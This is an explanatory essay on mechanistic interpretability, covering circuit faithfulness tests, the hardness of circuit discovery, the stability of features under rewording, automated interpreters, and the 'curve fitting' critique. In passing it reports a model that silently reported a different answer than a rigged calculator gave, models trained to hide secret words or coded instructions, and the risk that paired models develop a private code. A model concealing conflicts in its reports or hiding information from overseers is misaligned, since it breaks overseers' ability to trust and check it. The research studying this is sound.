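Circuit tracing can be used on a commercial model partly because error terms account for whatever the features fail to explain. The simplified diagrams, such as the one for Dallas and Austin, are also tested less strictly than OpenAI's circuits. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the diagrams could produce the behaviour alone, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks does work with the rest of the model held fixed. But closing a quotation is far simpler than writing a poem, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

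Researchers have tried to connect sparse and ordinary transformers by training one of each together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer model. To save computation, the researchers suggest training bridged models only on important kinds of behaviour, such as deception.

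Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) save computation in a similar way in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaving the rest as a single block. They applied this to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found the pieces that store these abbreviations and swapped the directions they write to. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

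This is a demanding test, because nothing in the decomposition's training rewarded pieces that could be rewired. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that it is also an easy case, since the model had memorised two short phrases. Broader targets need more pieces. A four-layer model uses 1,638 mechanisms for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and finding them took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

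## How can an explanation of a network be shown to be right?

Vigouroux and Sharkey had good evidence for their account of "np" and "pd" because they rewired the model and it behaved as they had predicted. Few explanations can be tested so directly. More often, researchers change a network's activations and check whether the outputs change as the explanation implies. Some of these tests cover much more of the explanation than others, and a wrong or very incomplete explanation can do well on the weaker ones.

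### What each test can prove

In the simplest test, researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. If the network still does the task, the circuit is sufficient, given the values they substituted for the rest. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers ablate only the circuit, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse models. Neither test shows what the parts compute, so someone who mistook the name movers in GPT-2 small for verb detectors would get the same score.

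Researchers use *activation patching* to trace a particular piece of information through a model. They run the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, such as whether John or Mary receives the flower, and copy one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer switches from "John" to "Mary", that activation carries the difference between the sentences. But it could carry the name itself or only the name's position, and researchers need more pairs of sentences to tell which.

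Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test an interpretation of a network. Researchers write down which part of the network computes which intermediate result, then make every swap of activations that should be harmless if they are right. In one example, a small transformer classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and the researchers claim that one attention head checks only that no bracket closes before it has opened. The strings "()()" and "((()" both pass this check, although only the first is balanced. Replacing the head's activation on "()()" with its activation on "((()" should therefore not change the classification. If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, its replacement activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making these swaps at every step, and compares the resulting loss with the original.

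A wrong interpretation will often fail this test, because it permits swaps that destroy information the network needs. But the test depends only on which inputs the interpretation treats as equivalent. It cannot distinguish a head that is active when a bracket closes too early from one that is active when no bracket does, since both sort the strings into the same two groups. A vague interpretation also permits fewer swaps, so it passes more easily. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching the score.

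A stricter test replaces real activations with ones computed from the explanation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons in the modular addition network with formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Researchers can also test a verbal description by having a person or a language model use it to predict the neuron's activation on each input. A true description can still fail this test if it is too imprecise. "Responds to curves", for example, does not specify whether a particular curve should produce an activation of 2 or 6, and later layers may depend on the difference.

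### The share of loss recovered

To turn such a test into a score, researchers often calculate the share of loss recovered:

share = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal loss, L_ablated is its loss with the relevant part destroyed, and L_explained is its loss with the explanation replacing that part. Suppose these are 3, 8 and 3.5. The explanation then recovers (8 − 3.5)/(8 − 3), or 90%, of the loss added by the ablation. This share depends on how much the ablation raises the loss. If L_ablated were 4.5, the same explanation would score 67%.

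A high share can also hide most of what the network learned, because the early gains in training are the cheapest. Suppose the loss of this invented network follows

L = 2 + C^(−0.1),

where C is the computing power used in training, as a fraction of what its developers actually used. At C = 1 the loss is 3. The table shows how much training would match explanations of different quality.

| Loss with the explanation | Share of loss recovered | Training compute for the same loss |
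|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 50% | 0.0004% |
| 3.5 | 90% | 1.7% |
| 3.25 | 95% | 11% |
| 3.05 | 99% | 61% |

The autoencoder for GPT-4 showed a similar gap, with 98.2% on a measure of this kind but only 10% when measured by training compute.

One writer on an online forum draws a pessimistic conclusion from this. The writer estimates that the work on curve detectors explains about half the loss, but probably well under a tenth of the information that training put into the detectors. Both numbers are rough. The curve study's 55% is a share of one detector's expected activation, not of the loss, and the "tenth" is a guess based on how quickly the returns to training usually diminish.

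The underlying point is still a serious problem for ambitious interpretability. If a good explanation has to match a model trained with 90% of the original compute, then in the invented example it would need to recover 99.8% of the loss. The argument matters less for narrow questions, since explaining how GPT-2 chooses between two names doesn't require explaining its knowledge of chemistry.

Average loss can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one token in a million, and an explanation that misses this behaviour raises the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, so in the example above the explanation could still recover more than 99.999% of the loss.

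### Scores that depend on the method

The share recovered can exceed 100% or fall below zero, despite its name. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used a similar score based on the model's preference for one continuation over another. One circuit in a small Pythia model scored 348%, and one in a Gemma model scored 7%.

A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. A score of 100% is therefore ambiguous too, because the effects of omitted components may cancel out. Suppose one head adds 3 to the margin for "John", another adds 2 and a third subtracts 2, giving a full margin of 3. A circuit with only the first head also has a margin of 3, so it scores 100% despite omitting the other two.

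A circuit's score can depend as much on the ablation method as on the circuit itself. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model had a large effect on scores. They concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, the name circuit in GPT-2 small scored 87% when activations in the rest of the model were replaced with averages over similar sentences. Averages over unrelated text would not have carried the information that a name should come next, so the circuit would have had to supply that too.

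Redwood Research argues against replacing a component's activation with either zero or its average. If a neuron is always either 1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Redwood recommends *resampling*, which uses the component's activation on another input chosen at random. This value is realistic but carries no information about the current input. Resampling therefore better matches the usual claim that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network could do without it. But an activation from another sentence may carry that sentence's answer, so resampling can push the model towards a wrong answer where an average would have been neutral.

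*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Among six circuits from earlier research, those deliberately built into a model met these criteria well, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

### One network, several explanations

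Even when a circuit reproduces the network perfectly, another circuit may do so as well. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network has six parts:

- v₁ equals x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
- v₆ is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂. Several smaller circuits give the same output on every input, and each is "minimal" in a different sense.

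| Circuit | Sense of "minimal" | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Quasi-minimal | At least one part is necessary, but others may be superfluous |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | No single part can go, but v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | Nothing can go, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works |

A researcher who found v₁ would conclude that the network copies x₂, while one who found v₂ and v₄ would conclude that it computes x₂ from x₁ and whether the two inputs differ. The two circuits share no parts, and testing one would not reveal the other.

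This ambiguity extends beyond one contrived network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A related difficulty is that sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same activations. Two explanations that predict the same behaviour may be equally useful for prediction, but someone who wants to know which procedure the network follows still needs to tell them apart.

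Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation, without having to choose one. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably work the same way.

They first tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list and 0.01 between those and the two that count. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different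 circuits.

If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. Also, two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and it is still unclear why.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Researchers generally look for small circuits because they are easier to understand. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) possible sets of heads. Researchers can't test them all, so they need a shortcut.

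In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that, if standard conjectures in computer science hold, many versions of this search have no algorithm that is fast on every network. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Many of the problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is good enough.

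Weaker goals take far fewer tests to reach. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a researcher can put the 144 heads in any order and test whether the first 72 can do the task. If they can, the next test uses the first 36, and if not, the first 108. After at most eight tests, the researcher finds a number k such that the first k heads can do the task but the first k − 1 cannot. Head k is then necessary to that circuit, although many of the others may be useless.

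The hardness proofs are about worst cases. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that training produces such networks. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier, as symmetry did in InceptionV1. But the proofs give no reason to expect this, so anyone who claims to have a fast method for finding the smallest circuits has to show that it works on trained networks. The proofs also concern how much computation it takes to find an explanation, not whether a short one exists, so they bear more on whether interpretability is practical at scale than on whether it is possible in principle.

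Hadad and colleagues had some success with small image networks by looking for *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. These sets give a minimum size for a faithful circuit. Calculating that minimum is also hard in the worst case, but existing software often does it quickly. In some runs, a simple search that removed one component at a time had already found a circuit of that minimum size. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the result shows only that worst-case hardness need not prevent success in practice.

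### Do explanations survive small changes to the input?

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes could still fail on inputs very close to those in the sample. Hadad and colleagues checked for such failures with a *verifier*, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region. They gave the same image to the full network and to a copy reduced to the circuit, then used the verifier to determine whether any slight change to the image could make the two outputs differ by more than a set amount.

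| Images | Circuits from sampled tests that held nearby | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

With the verifier used during the search, every circuit held, as the method guarantees, and the circuits were only slightly larger. But finding a circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes on average, compared with under a second for the sampled version.

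Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied similar tools to language models. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five model families, with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each sentence they chose a word with many dictionary senses and recorded how its activations changed when they reworded the text before it. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced every content word with a synonym, and a major change used a language model to rephrase the sentence. They then searched the range of activations that these rewordings produced for the point that changed the 20 strongest features the most.

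The overlap between the old and new top 20 is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If ten features are in both lists, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
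| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These overlaps mean that roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained for minor changes, and about 5 to 14 for major changes.

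Real synonyms may have less effect than this. If one rewording raises the first entry of an activation and another raises the second, the search can raise both at once, even if no sentence does. In one example, a prompt asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight strongest features concern biology. The search found a point where none of those four remained in the top eight. The rewording could be as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but Ladner and Althoff did not show that this substitution alone removes the features.

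They also measured how far any entry in each tool's output could be from what it is supposed to reproduce, over the whole range of activations. The search gives a lower bound on the largest such error. The verifier gives an upper bound by passing the entire range through the calculation and overestimating slightly wherever it cannot be exact. For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the upper bound was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model itself. The errors grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders. The verifier's overestimates cannot fully explain the growth in later layers, because the search also found larger errors there.

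Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty on the range of possible errors, which lowered the verified limit on the errors by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14. The median limit was still about 50, even though rewording typically moved no entry of the activation by more than about 0.7. In a separate test with much smaller changes, of up to 0.01, retraining raised the median limit from 11 to 30.

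Retraining did not make the top features stable either. The verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the original 20 would remain. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the underlying model, which changed its own prediction of the next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful autoencoder should show different features, so low overlap alone does not prove the autoencoder wrong. The error δ is better evidence of unfaithfulness because it compares the autoencoder with the model on the same activation.

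The guarantees also cover only one layer each. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole model would require every possible output of each layer to fall within the range checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the checked range was about five times too small. Even that combined guarantee would not show that the autoencoders had learned a feature for every dangerous concept in the model.

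## Can AI systems do the interpreting?

Human labour limits most of the methods described so far. Olah and colleagues spent months on ten curve detectors, whereas the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet produced 34 million candidate features for a single layer. A person who labelled one feature a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 283 years to label them all. Explaining a circuit takes longer than labelling a feature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that working out what the parts of one circuit do has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. If language models could do this work reliably, interpretability would be much more practical at scale. Researchers have used them to label features, trained them to read activations directly, and given them tools to run their own experiments.

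### Labelling features

Barez and colleagues describe the standard method for labelling features, which largely follows work that OpenAI researchers published in 2023:

1. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files".
2. A second model, the simulator, uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each word of some new text.
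3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

A feature with a low score goes back for another attempt. But a label can score high despite errors on weak activations. Suppose a feature's activations on five words are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, although the label misses the weaker activation.

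In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about one label in 300 scored 0.8 or more. Many of the neurons were probably polysemantic, so no short label would have fitted them. Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to label, but Korznikov and colleagues found that heavily restricted autoencoders got almost the same label scores as ordinary ones. Automation has therefore made labels easy to produce, but it hasn't shown that the labelled features are the right ones.

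### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A language model can also learn to take an activation as input and answer questions about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, known as the target. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At the placeholder, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

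h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle answers in ordinary text, and training pushes it towards the known right answer. Its roughly one million training examples included questions about instructions the target model had been following, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training a model with eight billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

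The team tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The gap was smaller, 59% to 52%, on another model that followed coded instructions without revealing them.

But an oracle's answer can be right without revealing anything about the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested an earlier reader of this kind on facts such as a country's currency. A version of Llama 3 that read the target's activations was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary Llama 3 that saw only the text and the question. The researchers also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations. A model that answered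 from the recovered text did about as well as the reader on most types of question.

The reader could therefore have worked out what the text said and answered from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the reader knowledge that the target lacked, and the reader made up answers from it. Such an answer can be factually correct and still be wrong about the target.

Karvonen, Chua and their co-workers partly addressed this problem. They trained copies of the target model on facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food. They then gave the oracle, which had never seen these facts, activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was evidently reading something from the activations, but the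 open models themselves could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly.

The oracles also tend to guess, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes remedies for made-up and vague answers, including better training conversations and activations from several layers at once.

### Turning activations into text and back

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method without this restriction. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate code is a few short paragraphs of English. One copy of the target model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation h into a description. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, turns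 the description back into an activation ĥ. The loss is the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, favours those that lead to a small error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to get closer to the original activation.

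The descriptions captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% after the second.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the team reworded descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

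The team also returned to the couplet about a rabbit, using Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time. This is causal evidence that the description had captured the planned rhyme.

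Descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check the descriptions against the passage, but they have no such record of what the model was "thinking", which is what they most want to know.

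*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction cannot fill this gap, because a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. For example, the verbalizer could write "a song about rivers" for every activation about tax law, and the reconstructor could learn the pairing. The reconstruction could then be perfect, and translating the description into French would not expose the mistake. Starting from real summaries makes such an extreme case unlikely.

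A milder version does occur. Bazzani and Mossing trained several natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). After the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model was solving maths problems and about when a book was written.

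The same experiments also produced some of the best evidence for the method. Qwen was usually better at identifying a writer's age group or native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions revealed information that Qwen could not readily report. This partly answers the objection that readers only recover the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so it needed the descriptions less.

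To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. This worked when they applied it briefly at the end of training, but longer use made the descriptions vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues instead trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that could fit a description. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three model families.

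### Agents that run experiments

An agent can go further by choosing its own experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents a system that searches real conversations for unexpected behaviour and investigates the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code. The function randomNum(max, min) adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The agent tested whether the names "max" and "min" were the cause by replacing them with "a" and "b", and Gemma then made the error in only one of 30 attempts. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

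This explanation concerns the prompt rather than Gemma's internals, but the team used thousands of such experiments to test whether tools for examining a model's internals help predict its behaviour. A language model read a conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the target model's behaviour. It predicted no better with access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

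The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. The experiment did not allow the predictor to change activations, so it did not test steering or activation patching.

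Other agents do study internals. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go.

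Agreement with published work was a poor test. Claude could recite the GPT-2 name circuit from memory, including the positions of individual heads. When the team mixed shuffled data into the experimental results, accuracy fell sharply only once shuffled data exceeded 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent, though memory may have helped at lower noise levels. Some published answers were also doubtful. One head that researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages.

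*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. For each component, the agent formed a hypothesis, wrote code to test it, and started again if the test failed. It then assigned the component one of five broad roles, described its job in words, and worked out what the whole circuit did.

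| Agent's model | Correct role | Quality of description (0–1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 44% of the components had the same role. The descriptions are a harder test, and none of the models did very well on them. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses, but then planned incomplete tests, wrote faulty code or left questions unresolved. Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model. These scores will probably be out of date soon, because they depend on general skills such as coding and experimental design.

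### Trusting an AI interpreter

An explanation from a language model may be easier to read than a circuit, but the language model is itself a network that nobody fully understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their verbalizer is a black box. They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given claim, and the verbalizer could infer information that the activation does not contain. A sparse autoencoder is less able to add such information, because it applies a simple calculation to the activation.

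Supporters of automation can reply that people don't have to trust an interpreter whose claims they can test. In one example, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 used it but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph, which doesn't rely on the verbalizer, supported this. Barez and colleagues recommend treating automated findings as hypotheses until a person or a causal experiment confirms them.

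Researchers can also automate testing. Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the weights of two attention heads that an agent says do the same job. If the agent is right, the model's output should barely change. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, so that a few true claims are not enough for the whole description to pass.

Barez and colleagues also want experts to review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. For 34 million features, that would be 1.7 million labels, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person at one label a minute. A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but even a 5% sample has only a one in 20 chance of including any particular mislabelled feature. One labelling model may also repeat the same mistake across every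 feature it examines.

Even millions of correct labels would not give a person an understanding of the whole network. At that scale, another AI system would probably have to summarise them. When an agent reports finding nothing dangerous, researchers also need to know how often it misses something dangerous. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this on mechanisms that researchers already understand or have planted. But the tools that had done well at uncovering planted behaviour failed to improve predictions about Gemma's ordinary behaviour, so success on planted examples may not carry over to natural ones.

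## Are neural networks only fitting curves?

AI systems can automate interpretation only if networks contain something that an explanation could describe. Some critics doubt that they do, and say that neural networks only fit curves to data. They may mean that training leaves no mechanism to find, that the mechanism has no short description, or that it consists of shallow rules and patterns that people cannot see. Evidence against one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

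### What Pearl meant

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, popularized the description of neural networks as curve fitting. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting".

Pearl was talking about what a system can learn from data. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) describes a "ladder of causation". The lowest rung covers associations, such as the one between malaria and fever. The next covers the effects of actions ("What if we ban cigarettes?"), and the one above that covers what would have happened otherwise ("What if I had finished high school?"). Associations alone can't answer questions on the higher rungs. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm,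 but we can't tell from that correlation alone that pushing the needle down would leave the weather unchanged.

This is a limit on what can be learned from data, but it doesn't imply that a network is impossible to understand. A network that had learned only associations could still compute them by steps a person could follow. Pearl also told Quanta Magazine that he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

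Pearl later withdrew part of the claim. He told his co-author in an interview (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*) that the restrictions no longer hold for language models, because text can contain information about causes. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner would have lived if one of two riflemen had held his fire. After some prompting, it explained that the other rifleman's shot would still have killed the prisoner.

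Pearl still believed that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need the same prompting again for a similar problem about inoculations. Researchers could test the first claim by looking inside the network. The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a modest example of such a test. It showed that Haiku had an intermediate step, the state Dallas is in, that later steps depended on, although this is far from a causal model of the world.

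### Can a fitted curve have a mechanism?

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) come closer to denying that there is anything for mechanistic interpretability to find. They argue that brains and artificial networks both adjust huge numbers of parameters until they fit the world, without learning the rules that generated the data. In their view, such models "do not learn a simple, human-interpretable representation of the world".

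Their argument depends on the difference between interpolation (predicting cases that lie among the examples) and extrapolation (predicting cases outside them). Suppose the examples lie on a parabola. A scientist who finds the formula can predict points anywhere on the curve, while a flexible model that only fits the examples will fail outside their range. But if the examples cover nearly every case that matters, the flexible model can predict well without the formula.

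Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with FaceNet, a face recognition network with 140 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 200 million pictures of eight million people, and it can recognise people who were not among them. Hasson and colleagues say it would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones.

A model that only interpolates can still have a readable mechanism, however. This invented network has three neurons and fits the curve y = x² at the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

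f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

| x | Network | x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 19 | 25 |
| 10 | 44 | 100 |

This network approximates squaring by joining three straight lines, with slopes of 1, 3 and 5, and no part of it squares a number. Anyone who reads the weights can see this and calculate how far its output for 10 will be from 100. It is true that the network only fits the curve, and that description is also the beginning of a mechanistic explanation.

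The training objective also doesn't determine what kind of solution a network finds. The modular addition network first memorised its training answers and later switched to adding angles on a circle. Both solutions fit the training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that networks usually become simpler inside when they make such a switch, which is hard to explain if they only accumulate examples.

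The modular addition network refutes the claim that fitted networks never contain an algorithm, but it doesn't show that large language models contain many. Modular addition follows an exact rule, unlike most of what people write. Hasson and colleagues could also reply that the network was still interpolating, because the test questions lay among the training questions. That is true, but it interpolated using an algorithm that researchers could write down.

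Some supporters of direct fit also expect networks to learn something recognisable. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggests that, with enough data, a network's representations will approximate the objects and scenes that produced the images. Hasson and colleagues warn that such structure belongs to the world more than to the network. Olah would be unlikely to object, since he wrote, in a passage evhub quotes, that understanding a model has to involve understanding its data.

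### Is there a short description?

A network could have a mechanism that is too long for anyone to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code and can teach it, but they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, even though they can inspect every weight.

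Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to need an enormous number of rules, and however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter. People have tried for centuries to put Go into instruction books, largely without success. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because so much of the relevant knowledge is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts.

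They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet. These attempts had trouble getting below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the smaller networks.

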